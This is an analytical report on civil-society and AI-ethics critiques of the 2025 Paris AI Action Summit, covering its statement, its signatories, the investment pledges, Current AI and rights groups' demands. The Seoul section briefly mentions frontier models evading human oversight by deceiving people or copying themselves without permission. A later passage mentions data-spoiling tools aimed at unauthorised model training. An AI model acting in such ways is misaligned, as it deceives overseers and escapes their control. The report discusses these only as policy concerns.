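# Civil-society and AI-ethics critiques of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

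## What the Paris summit was and what it produced

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea continued in Seoul in May 2024. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, including several dozen heads of state. The meeting closed with a non-binding text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

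Rights groups (non-governmental organisations that campaign on human, digital, social or environmental rights) and AI-ethics scholars accused the summit of serving industry and investors and neglecting present harms. Safety advocates (the researchers, campaigners and company figures who worry most about the most advanced systems) separately accused it of dropping frontier risk.

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, as when a welfare agency's fraud-scoring software singles out disabled claimants for inspection. Frontier risk is the severe harm that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, might cause. At the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit, ministers gave the example of a model that helps a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons (*Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024). Existential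 risk is the part of frontier risk that concerns human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future.

### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

The first summit was small. CSIS puts the cap at 100 people, though the official figure in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is about 150, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with the European Union (EU). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, which could occur if somebody misused a model on purpose or if its developers failed to keep it in line with human intentions. The signatories were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology,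 and admitted that nobody fully understood what these models could do.

At Bletchley Park, the governments backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and several agreed with developers that states should test new models before release. Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute, a public body for such tests. The summit's declaration has a passage on fairness, bias and privacy, and the chair recorded that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency as frontier risks. But the joint agenda at the end of the declaration covers only frontier AI.

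Ministers in Seoul kept that agenda and added innovation and inclusivity. Two promises made in Seoul were due in Paris. In one, sixteen AI companies from places including the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it measures the risks of its frontier models. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, each company had to state the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that point.

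The other promise came from 27 countries and the EU, which said they would work out shared thresholds for when the risk from a frontier model would be severe without added safeguards. To set these thresholds, governments must first decide which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. The ministers had two kinds in mind: a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, and its ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to collaborate on thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit, but did not pledge to adopt any. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* used firmer language, calling this the first agreement among countries to develop shared thresholds. The United States signed, while China took part in the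 discussions but is not among the signatories.

### Why France changed the name and the agenda

The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. Seoul dropped "safety" from the title and Paris added "action", which CSIS interpreted as a French reference to the adoption of AI. President Emmanuel Macron wanted the summit to focus on opportunity, particularly investment in France, and he arrived with €109 billion in investment commitments.

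There was also a substantive disagreement, which was public well before the summit. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, traced it to a report by the French government's AI commission, whose co-chair, Anne Bouverot, went on to organise the summit as Macron's special envoy. The commission largely dismissed frontier risk as hype. It feared that rules justified by that risk would make it more expensive to enter the market and so leave AI development to the firms that already dominated it, most of them American. One of its examples was a US executive order that required cloud providers to report foreign customers who train powerful models. Washington presented the order as a precaution, but the commission saw it as a way to slow foreign competitors and spy on them. France instead promoted "open" innovation, with models that others can freely use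 and build on, an approach that also suited the French start-up Mistral AI. Pouget thought this message could appeal to many countries, but warned that Paris would have to show it was doing more than protecting its own companies.

The organisers made their case in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. Their best argument was that many countries had been left out. Only seven took part in all the major international AI initiatives, they wrote, and 119 took part in none. A government in the second group may well worry most about having no AI of its own and no say in anyone else's. The organisers also objected to the concentration of the market in a few private hands and to an energy demand they called unsustainable, citing a forecast that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. Bouverot wrote of moving "from science fiction to reality", and the organisers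 argued that Bletchley Park had started a scientific consensus on safety and that it was time for technical solutions and common standards.

More than 700 people worked on the preparations in five groups, alongside a public consultation. The five work streams were:

- public-interest AI, meaning AI that serves public needs and not private profit, with shared data and open tools
- the future of work
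- innovation and culture, including copyright and payment for creators
- trust in AI, which took in safety, security and disinformation
- global governance of AI

The charge that the earlier summits were narrow has some merit. Bletchley Park brought together fewer than thirty countries to talk mainly about one class of risk. An assessment on eTrade for all called Paris a success because it moved the debate towards innovation and the public good. But France could have widened the agenda without dropping the older one, since the ministers in Seoul had covered innovation, inclusivity and risk thresholds in a single text. The organisers did not announce that they were dropping it, and in their press kit they promised that the summit's results would address how to identify and control "the serious risks that could result from malicious use" and would take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments.

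### What the statement contains

Governments had nearly settled the wording of the summit statement before the summit began, so speeches and protests there could have very little influence on it. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that the EU's member states approved the text on the evening of 6 February. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which went to delegations the next day, is almost word for word the final one. One of the few changes replaced a line about having worked towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" with a weaker one in which participants only take note of discussions elsewhere.

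The signatories set themselves six priorities:

- to make AI more accessible and so reduce digital divides
- to ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- to help innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- to encourage uses of AI that are good for work, labour markets and sustainable growth
- to make AI sustainable for people and the planet
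- to reinforce international cooperation on governance

The statement then lists three actions. Nine countries (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia) launched a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which became known as Current AI. Italy signed the statement but reserved its position on the platform because "there are not enough details about it available to date". On energy, the signatories reported that they had discussed AI's energy use, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory on AI's power consumption at the International Energy Agency. On jobs, they backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on workplaces and training. Apart from the platform, the actions consist of discussion and data gathering, and the statement gives no deadlines or sums of money.

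A separate initiative went a little further on the environment. France launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with two United Nations agencies. The French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, but only ten countries had joined.

The statement mentions human rights twice. The signatories want an approach that will enable AI to be "human rights based", and they call for a "global reflection" that covers human rights law, gender equality, consumer protection and several other subjects. They do not commit to changing any law or stopping any practice, and the text does not contain the words "discrimination" or "surveillance". A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits, so it does not cover military systems. The organisers had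 been outspoken about market concentration, but only three words of the statement address it, in the priority on innovation.

The statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. They then promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", meaning disinformation and similar problems. The word "risks" appears nowhere else. The statement has nothing on frontier models, weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that were due.

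### Who signed

News reports and analyses put the number of countries that signed the summit declaration at anywhere from 57 to 61, mainly because the list kept changing. The French presidency's version of 11 February has 73 numbered entries. The first 58 are states, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, making 58 countries. The EU and the African Union Commission bring its total to 60 signatories. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also gives 60, but describes them all as countries. French officials had said that more governments might sign in the hours after the event, the Deccan Herald reported. Two days later, Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the same two bodies, 63 in all. CSIS gives 61 for countries and regional blocs together, so the count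 of 61 countries is likely but not certain.

The French list also includes entries missing from the Canadian one, such as the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the AI company Hugging Face. Civil society was not uniformly hostile to the text, since these additional entries also include two organisations that speak for the public, the European consumer group BEUC and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group.

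### The American and British refusals

The United States gave no official reason for staying out, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, but several unofficial ones circulated. heise's *AI summit in Paris* relayed a Politico report that the Americans disliked the language about "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI, and CSIS also cites the emphasis on multilateral bodies. Torchio (2025) wrote in *The Paris Summit* that the US delegation objected to references to the environment, a role for the United Nations and existential risk. The last objection is puzzling because neither the final statement nor the 7 February draft mentions existential risk. If the Americans did object to such a reference, it was removed before the summit opened.

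A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a fellow peer that July. She added that the UK had agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Some reports said Britain did not want to break with the United States, but the prime minister's office denied it, saying "This isn't about the US". The official reason does fit the text, which never mentions national security. Still, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with.

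The United States came closest to explaining its decision not to sign in Vice President JD Vance's speech to leaders on 11 February. According to Roll Call's (2025) transcript, he said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Spectator's *Read* reprinted his statement that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He mainly argued that "excessive regulation" could kill a young industry, and he attacked the EU's rules on privacy and online content as a burden on smaller firms. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported that he also warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, without naming China, which had signed the declaration.

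Macron answered later in the day that AI needed rules if people were to trust it. He also said he favoured cutting red tape, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to reduce it. CSIS concluded that Vance and Macron agreed on the main point, which was to talk less about rights and risks and more about investment.

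## Investment deals, national champions and the public-interest fund

The day before the summit opened, Macron announced that private investors would put €109 billion into AI in France over the coming years. He called this the "equivalent for France" of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that Donald Trump unveiled in January, as Desmarais reported in *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit*. The charge that the summit was a showcase for industry and investors is based largely on this sum and the other deals that companies and governments announced that week.

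### What made up the €109 billion

The package was very large by French standards. Foreign companies announce investments in France at the annual Choose France event, and France Diplomatie (2025) put the combined total for all editions since 2018 at €46.9 billion.

Most of the new money was for data centres, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered €30–50 billion and Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, offered €20 billion, together 46 to 64 per cent of the total. Stargardter, writing for Reuters, listed the other large pledges using information from the Élysée and the companies.

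| Investor | Pledge | Details |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, through the investment fund MGX | €30–50 billion | A data-centre campus of up to 1 gigawatt (GW) |
| Brookfield | €20 billion | Mostly data centres |
| Fluidstack, an AI cloud company | €10 billion | First phase of a supercomputer, under a memorandum of understanding |
| Digital Realty, a data-centre landlord | Up to €6 billion | Sites around Paris and in Marseille |
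| Apollo, an asset manager | $5 billion | First tranche of funding for AI-related energy |
| Amazon | At least €1.2 billion | Part of a €6 billion cloud programme |
| Equinix, a data-centre firm | €630 million | Part of a €750 million pledge |

Some of these investments were already public before the summit. Amazon had made its pledge at Choose France in May 2024, and Macron and the UAE's president signed the Emirati deal in Paris on 6 February, just before the summit, according to Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025). Only Amazon's was clearly an old pledge announced again. Its €1.2 billion is about 1 per cent of the package, and even the whole €6 billion programme would be less than 6 per cent. The package was therefore largely new, but much of it was still tentative. The largest investor had left itself €20 billion of leeway, and a memorandum of understanding is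 usually a statement of intent.

On 11 February von der Leyen presented InvestAI, the EU's plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Her total included €150 billion that a group of about 20 investors and companies, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, had promised to invest over five years. More than 60 European companies backed the group's initiative, including Airbus, Siemens and Mistral. Desmarais reported that the group also planned to work with the European Commission on a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework", starting with a discussion for "a select group of CEOs". Governments court investors at many summits, but these investors were also going to help rewrite the rules that applied to them. That supports the critics better than the size of any pledge does, and the EU did later retreat from parts of its AI law.

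### What investors had delivered by late 2026

A year after the summit, the progress the French government could report was mainly in land and grid connections. The Ministère chargé de l’Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), a press release of 30 January, reported 63 sites suitable for data centres, of which developers had secured 26. Thirteen developers had announced projects at the summit or at Choose France events, and more than three-quarters of them had a site or were securing one. Developers wanted 28.6 GW of power in total, and about a fifth of that, 5.8 GW, had both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid. These figures mix the summit's projects with later ones, and much work remains between securing a site and operating a data centre.

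The Emirati campus is now a €50 billion project at Fouju, a village of 650 people between Paris and Fontainebleau. MGX is funding it with Mistral, the American chip designer Nvidia and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. The first phase should be complete in 2028, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. Brookfield's main site is near Cambrai in northern France. EY's *Etude d'impact économique, social et environnemental de la filière des datacenters* (2025), a study for the industry, projected that 400 of its planned 1,000 megawatts would be running by 2030.

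The pledges grew further at Choose France in June 2026, where the government announced 71 projects worth €93 billion, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit*. Brookfield raised its pledge from €20 billion to €30 billion and added a second site. MGX and Bpifrance said they would soon choose their own second site, worth about €7.5 billion. The largest pledge came from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, which wants to build 5 GW of data centres for up to €75 billion.

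Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gave a higher total for the same event than the government's €93 billion, probably because the two totals count SoftBank's €75 billion pledge differently. The government's total can include only the first phase, which costs €45 billion and is due by 2031, because the full pledge plus the other large AI pledges would exceed €93 billion. Chang also reported warnings from officials and investors that grid limits and permits could delay construction. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, repeated Bloomberg's observation that much of Macron's plan depends on money and infrastructure he does not control.

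Europe as a whole moved more slowly, and the EU did not launch its scheme for "AI gigafactories" (very large AI data centres) until November 2026. The scheme is part of InvestAI and could raise more than €30 billion, according to Euronews' *L’UE lance l’initiative AI Gigafactories* (2026).

Large data centres take years to build, so the lack of finished ones does not show that the 2025 pledges were empty. The sites, the grid commitments and Brookfield's increase suggest that at least some of the investors were serious and that the €109 billion was more than publicity. This does not address the rights groups' criticism, since most of them objected to the investments because they expected them to go ahead.

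### Sovereignty, foreign capital and Mistral

French ministers presented the data centres as a gain in sovereignty, by which they meant less dependence on foreign technology. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that initiated the Hiatus coalition against the spread of AI, argued in *AI Action Summit* that this supposed sovereignty rested on foreign capital. The pledges support this argument. The two largest investors were Emirati and Canadian, and MGX was also backing Stargate, the American project that Macron wanted to match.

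La Quadrature's other target was Mistral, France's national champion in AI, meaning the domestic company that the government promotes as its contender in the world market. Around the time of the summit, the government announced a series of AI partnerships in health, education, the armed forces and the employment agency France Travail, and La Quadrature described Mistral as the centrepiece of most of them. Mistral also announced a supercomputer and a joint project with Helsing, a European defence company whose AI is in strike drones deployed in Ukraine. Yet its shareholders include Nvidia and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whom La Quadrature called active supporters of Trump. (Safety advocates had a separate complaint about the promotion of Mistral.)

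La Quadrature's point about Mistral's American shareholders is weaker than it looks, because the group did not say how large their stakes are or what influence they bring. A company can take foreign money and still make its own decisions in Paris. The group's objection to the partnerships themselves does not depend on who owns Mistral, since the state could use a French-owned system for the same purpose as an American one. La Quadrature expected the state to automate whole parts of the bureaucracy with AI to save money, just after parliament had passed an austerity budget.

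Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, an American research group, attended as delegates and were more concerned about the market. They argued that governments had accepted a story that countries are in an urgent race. A government that cares only about speed will turn to the firms that can build fastest, which are the few that already control the infrastructure and the routes to customers. Nobody then asks what the technology is for, and they feared it was often for surveillance, control and replacing workers. They also disliked the prominence of military AI in Paris, which they saw as a product of the same thinking.

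AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group with offices in Germany and Switzerland, thought Europe had chosen the wrong kind of AI. Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, summed up the European approach as "copy-paste the US". Its premise was that Europe needed bigger models, bigger data centres and lighter rules. They preferred smaller systems built for particular problems, which use less energy and are cheap enough for organisations other than the largest companies to develop. La Quadrature went further than either group and opposed the acceleration itself.

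The best reply to all three is that European capacity is itself a remedy for American dominance. Groupe d’études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025) puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4 per cent. With so small a share, European companies and public bodies that want to use advanced AI will mostly have to rent it from American suppliers, on terms they have little power to change. By this reasoning, the summit's package was too small. In a policy paper published the same month, Groupe d’études géopolitiques (2025) estimated that France would need €250–300 billion for its share of AI computing in 2030 to match its share of the world economy.

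The reply works well against La Quadrature, which did not explain how Europe could avoid dependence without building anything, but less well against AI Now. A data centre in France is subject to French law and is taxed there, but it does little for competition if it runs American software for American clients. Mistral has come close to conceding this. According to *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026), Mistral argued in July 2026 that France should reserve its nuclear power for European firms rather than sell it to American giants. Mistral would benefit from such a rule, but it would have little need for one if building in France were enough.

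The sums also support AlgorithmWatch's argument. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent about $76 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to figures in the French Tech Journal. The French package, which investors will spend over many years, was worth $112 billion when Macron announced it. Europe can still reduce its dependence without matching that spending, but it is unlikely to outspend these companies.

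### Nuclear power, local conflicts and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

Macron responded to concerns about the energy these data centres would use by saying that France had plenty of nuclear electricity and companies only needed to connect to it. "Plug, baby, plug", he told the summit, playing on Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill". He had a point about carbon emissions, because the same computation causes far lower emissions in France than in a country that burns coal or gas for its electricity. Müller and Spielkamp objected that leaders were using "clean" nuclear energy as a reason not to worry about how much AI consumes, and La Quadrature added that the nuclear expansion carries its own dangers.

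Low-carbon electricity also does not help the people who live near a data centre. La Quadrature said the rapid growth of data centres in Marseille had delayed the electrification of the docks used by cruise ships. The docks and the data centres were competing for the same electricity. The ships therefore keep their engines running in port, and residents of the Saint-Antoine district breathe the fumes. Digital Realty's pledge includes more data centres in the city.

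The data-centre campus planned for Fouju has since drawn local opposition. It would have 11 buildings, each 20 metres high, and draw around 850 MW. It would also have 613 backup generators, which need regular test runs, and 680 cooling systems that a local environmental group fears could release long-lasting chemicals. The group said it did not oppose all data centres, only "monsters like this one". The developers expect the campus to create 300 to 500 jobs, which is at least €100 million of investment per job. About 100 people held a protest picnic in May 2026, but other residents look forward to the tax revenue, which should bring millions of euros a year to a village whose present budget is €650,000, Terra Daily reported.

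La Quadrature had predicted that the government would respond to such objections by weakening the procedures for raising them. Macron told investors at the summit that he would simplify red tape. The French parliament was then debating a bill that, according to the group, would let data-centre projects bypass local planning and environmental protections. The ordinary procedures still applied at Fouju, where the regional environmental authority called the project's scale "extraordinary" in a published opinion and the public could comment on the plans.

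The summit's own initiative was France's Coalition for Sustainable AI. Its founding document creates no enforceable obligations, and Müller and Spielkamp called it window-dressing. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* criticises it for the same reason and adds that it had no funding. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, did not oppose the summit as a whole. Kak and Myers West noticed that speakers in Paris tended to discuss AI as a tool for helping the environment, which drew attention away from the strain AI puts on it.

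The coalition helped to make AI's energy use a subject of international politics, and Müller and Spielkamp welcomed the start of this debate. But nothing in the coalition could have changed the plans for a site like Fouju, because a member could build the largest campus in Europe and remain in good standing.

### Current AI and the meaning of "public interest"

Current AI, the statement's public-interest platform, was the main attempt in Paris to fund alternatives to commercial AI. It started with $400 million (€387 million) from the French and other governments, foundations and companies, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). It planned to widen access to datasets, invest in open-source tools that make AI more transparent, and measure AI's effects on society and the environment.

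The initial fund was about 0.4 per cent of the €109 billion package, though the comparison is a little unfair because investors expect their money back and Current AI's donors do not. The French state's use of its own resources is a more useful comparison. The state gave Current AI €100 million. According to La Quadrature, it also promised four times as much, €400 million, in subsidies for data centres, and Bpifrance was to invest a hundred times as much, €10 billion, in AI companies.

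Seventeen months later, in July 2026, the fund had barely grown. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that commitments had passed $400 million and that Current AI had only just started spending. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, compared the goal to the World Wide Web, which anyone can use for free.

Several of the summit's critics still welcomed the public-interest fund, Current AI. Access Now saw it as a counterweight to private monopolies and asked it to support digital-rights movements and marginalised groups. Müller and Spielkamp found it encouraging that some of the money was going to the fund. Kak and Myers West also supported it, but expected it to fail unless governments confronted a market they described as rigged in favour of a few giants. The summit statement did little towards that, with only three words on market concentration.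 Current AI (2025) lists Google and Salesforce among its core partners. Bdeir responds that they are "funders", not investors, and so have no claim to a return. But a fund that depends on Google may still find it awkward to finance work that would reduce Google's market share.

There was also little agreement on what the fund was for. Speakers at the summit used the phrase "public interest" constantly, but Creative Commons (2025) joked that civil-society groups could fill several volumes with their definitions of such terms. The most thorough criticism came from Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and spoke on a panel about public-interest AI in Paris. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, she argued that most projects described as public-interest AI simply supply more AI. Some help universities or charities build their own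 systems, often copies of what industry already makes, such as language models for European languages. Others try to make existing systems less biased, or apply AI to social problems that, in her view, really need political will.

Birhane was especially doubtful about better data, which is one of Current AI's main aims. A more accurate model may only make surveillance more accurate. A large, representative set of health data may benefit the company that obtains it without helping patients. Birhane thought such projects rarely change who holds power over the technology, but did not dismiss all of them.

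She proposed spending the money instead on holding AI companies and governments to account. She wanted independent audits whose results regulators and others can act on, and public registers of the AI systems governments buy, the energy and water data centres use, and what companies spend on lobbying. She also wanted funders to support people who can push back, such as unions of African data workers, worker-owned cooperatives, investigative journalists and lawyers who take companies to court. She argued that people must also be able to refuse a system, and her proposal included tools to help them do so, such as software that spoils data for anyone who trains a model on it without permission.

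This programme is more concrete than what the summit produced, and it addresses present harms more directly than a new dataset would. It overlaps with Current AI's plans to make AI more transparent and measure its effects. Birhane's list also includes some new technology, such as Maori language tools that the community develops for itself. The hard case for her is the example Stanciuc used to introduce Current AI, a farmer in rural India who wants to identify a plant disease and whose language today's AI barely handles. An audit could document that failure, but somebody would still have to build a system that works for the farmer. Birhane would judge that system by whether such farmers have any control over it.

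## What rights groups asked for, who was invited and what followed

Shortly before the summit, Le Monde published a joint letter from Amnesty International France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme and about a hundred other groups. The letter was the closest that rights groups came to a common programme for the summit. Its signatories included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, La Quadrature du Net, a French trade union, a network of mental health organisations and a media alliance in Zimbabwe.

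### The joint letter and two of its figures

The groups complained that politicians saw AI only in terms of growth, productivity and profit. The English version, European Civic Forum's *Joint statement* (2025), lists harms that AI was already causing, many through its use by public authorities. An Austrian employment service had used an algorithm that did not direct women towards IT jobs, and welfare agencies in France, Denmark and the Netherlands had profiled claimants. The groups also objected to predictive policing, border surveillance and Lavender, an AI targeting tool that they blamed for the deaths of thousands of civilians in Gaza. They described the use of generative AI to spread disinformation and make sexual images of women and children. Their last examples, from the AI supply chain, included cobalt mining and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content for OpenAI for less than two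 dollars an hour.

They called for "binding frameworks" centred on human rights and the environment, but did not say who should adopt them or what penalties should back them. They thought the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, was too weak on surveillance and predictive policing, and pointed out that European companies could still profit from exporting surveillance tools. They also wanted people to be able to reject AI altogether.

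Two of the letter's figures are looser than they look. The groups wrote that an American tool for predicting reoffending had labelled Black defendants "high risk" twice as often as white ones. The figure appears to come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, in which the American news organisation compared scores given to defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their records over the next two years. Its counts for 6,150 defendants give these rates:

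| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

The near doubling applies only to people who did not reoffend. Among all defendants the ratio is about 1.7, and part of that gap reflects different rates of reoffending, which ProPublica measured by new arrests. The letter therefore misstated the finding and left out the troubling part, that the mistakes fell mostly on Black defendants who did not reoffend.

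ProPublica reported that Northpointe, the company behind the tool, disputes the analysis. A medium or high rating did mean nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. But if the police arrest one group more often, a score equally reliable for both will usually flag more innocent members of that group. Better software cannot remove this conflict, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The signatories also objected that even an unbiased tool would distract from reforming the prisons.

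The other figure is a forecast that by 2027 generative AI "will require" as much electricity as Argentina or the Netherlands. It resembles a 2023 estimate by Alex de Vries, a data scientist at the Dutch central bank, described in Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*. De Vries calculated that if current trends continued, Nvidia would be shipping 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027. Running at full capacity, those servers would use at least 85.4 terawatt-hours a year. The letter presents this conditional estimate for AI servers in general as a certainty about generative AI.

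The size of the estimate has held up well, though. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 TWh in total in 2025, and consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50 per cent that year. If AI-focused centres made up just 8 per cent of the 2025 total and their consumption keeps growing at that rate, it will pass 85 TWh in 2027. De Vries also left out cooling, which on average adds 50 per cent to a data centre's energy use.

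### Hiatus and the case for refusal

La Quadrature du Net signed the letter, but Hiatus, a coalition of French groups it had started, took a more radical position. In its founding manifesto, included in La Quadrature's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*, the coalition calls for resistance to the mass deployment of AI and "a drastic limitation of its uses". Many of its complaints also appear in the letter, but the coalition added the loss of skills at work, from farming to the arts, and managers' use of AI to tighten control over staff.

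The two texts differ most in what they expect from the law. The letter's signatories treated the AI Act as a protection with gaps that lawmakers could close. Hiatus thought the Act existed mainly to promote a booming market. If so, better drafting would do little good, because it would reassure buyers and so speed up the deployment that the coalition opposed. Hiatus also argued that Europe had probably already lost the AI race and was wasting public money by trying to catch up.

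The coalition accepted that some applications might serve the general interest but did not name any. Its central demand is therefore hard to assess, since a "drastic limitation" could ban automated welfare checks but spare medical research, or it could stop nearly everything.

### What the public consultation proposed

The organisers had consulted the public online through Make.org, a French civic participation platform. From September to November 2024, 11,661 people submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes. Make.org's report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), sorts the results into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

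Popular ideas among participants included stronger legal frameworks and limiting AI to specific uses and sectors. The second is close to what Hiatus wanted. Participants disagreed about the proposal to "Stop the use of AI", about using AI to streamline public administration and about bringing it into schools. The government's new AI partnerships cover both public administration and schools. The participants chose to take part, so they may not be typical of the French public, but their answers suggest that support for the rights groups' demands extends beyond a few activists.

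The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, charities, unions and scientific bodies. The whole exercise produced five priorities for the summit.

| Priority | What participants proposed | What the statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | Scientific cooperation on AI risks, and ways for civil society and the Global South to take part | Support for a planned UN scientific panel and global dialogue |
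| Safe AI | A report card on companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight | A line that "notes" the voluntary commitments |
| Education and work | A global education initiative, and a task force on disruption to jobs | A network of observatories on workplaces and training |
| Environment | A public ranking of efficient AI, and mandatory efficiency standards | A discussion of energy use, and an observatory on power consumption |
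| Public interest | AI for health, climate action and the fight against disinformation | Current AI, and a promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity |

All five subjects survived in some form. The proposals that disappeared were mostly those that would have put pressure on companies, by ranking them publicly or making them meet a standard. Governments kept what they could deliver through research and funding. A text that around 60 countries must accept will always be weaker than a list of experts' wishes, and mandatory standards were probably never achievable in Paris. But a report card on companies was achievable, because it needs no law or unanimous agreement, and the organisers had promised to take stock of what companies had done.

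### Who could take part

On the day the summit opened, Amnesty International (2025) called the role of civil society in the main programme "wholly inadequate". It accused the organisers of failing to support activists and community representatives who needed visas to enter France, and of not setting aside the resources for an equal dialogue. Access Now attended, as did some of its partners, particularly those in the EU, but it regretted that so few civil-society organisations were invited, especially from the "global majority", a term for the regions outside the rich West where most people live. In *AI Summit* (2025), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 also blamed the cost of attending and opaque invitation procedures. None of the three groups gave figures, so it is hard to know how large the imbalance was.

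Others saw a more open event. Birhane criticised most public-interest AI projects but praised the summit's "diverse participation pool" and considered it progress on the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* describes regular consultations by the working groups, open calls for ideas and a week of side events with hundreds of organisations. Partnership on AI brings together companies, academics and civil society. The summit's steering committee included Alondra Nelson, a prominent advocate of AI rights and former White House science adviser, who also spoke at Macron's dinner for leaders at the Élysée.

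These accounts are compatible because the preparations and side events were much easier to join than the official summit. Brandusescu and Sieber belonged to the working group on public-interest AI, yet they wrote in *The Paris AI Summit* (2025) that civil society had once again had to organise its own events, such as a symposium on public participation in AI.

Because the statement was nearly settled before the summit, taking part in the earlier stages mattered more for influence than being invited to the main event. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank that signed the joint letter, valued the public consultation but complained that civil society is usually heard only after decisions are made. In Paris the consultation came before the statement, but the statement still left out its firmest proposals.

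The choice of speakers affected what people discussed. ARTICLE 19 noticed that the summit focused on AI in private companies and neglected its use in welfare, migration and law enforcement, where it often affects people with little power to object. Birhane found hardly any discussion of state surveillance or of the ties between technology companies and the military. If more people from affected communities had spoken, they would probably have raised these subjects, whether or not that changed the statement.

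### The argument over deregulation

Throughout the summit, ARTICLE 19 heard the assumption that regulation holds back innovation. It called this a false dilemma and argued that rules based on human rights make technology more reliable, win public trust and spare companies expensive lawsuits. In *Three Fallacies*, Nelson (2025) made a similar case to the leaders at the Élysée. She said environmental standards had driven the development of the catalytic converter and aviation rules had produced safer aircraft.

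Her examples show that regulation can encourage innovation, but not that every rule will. Engineers can measure exhaust emissions and design a device to reduce them, but much of the AI Act requires companies to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, duties whose effect on new products is harder to predict. The critics were right to deny that rights and innovation generally conflict, but a particular rule may still do more harm than good.

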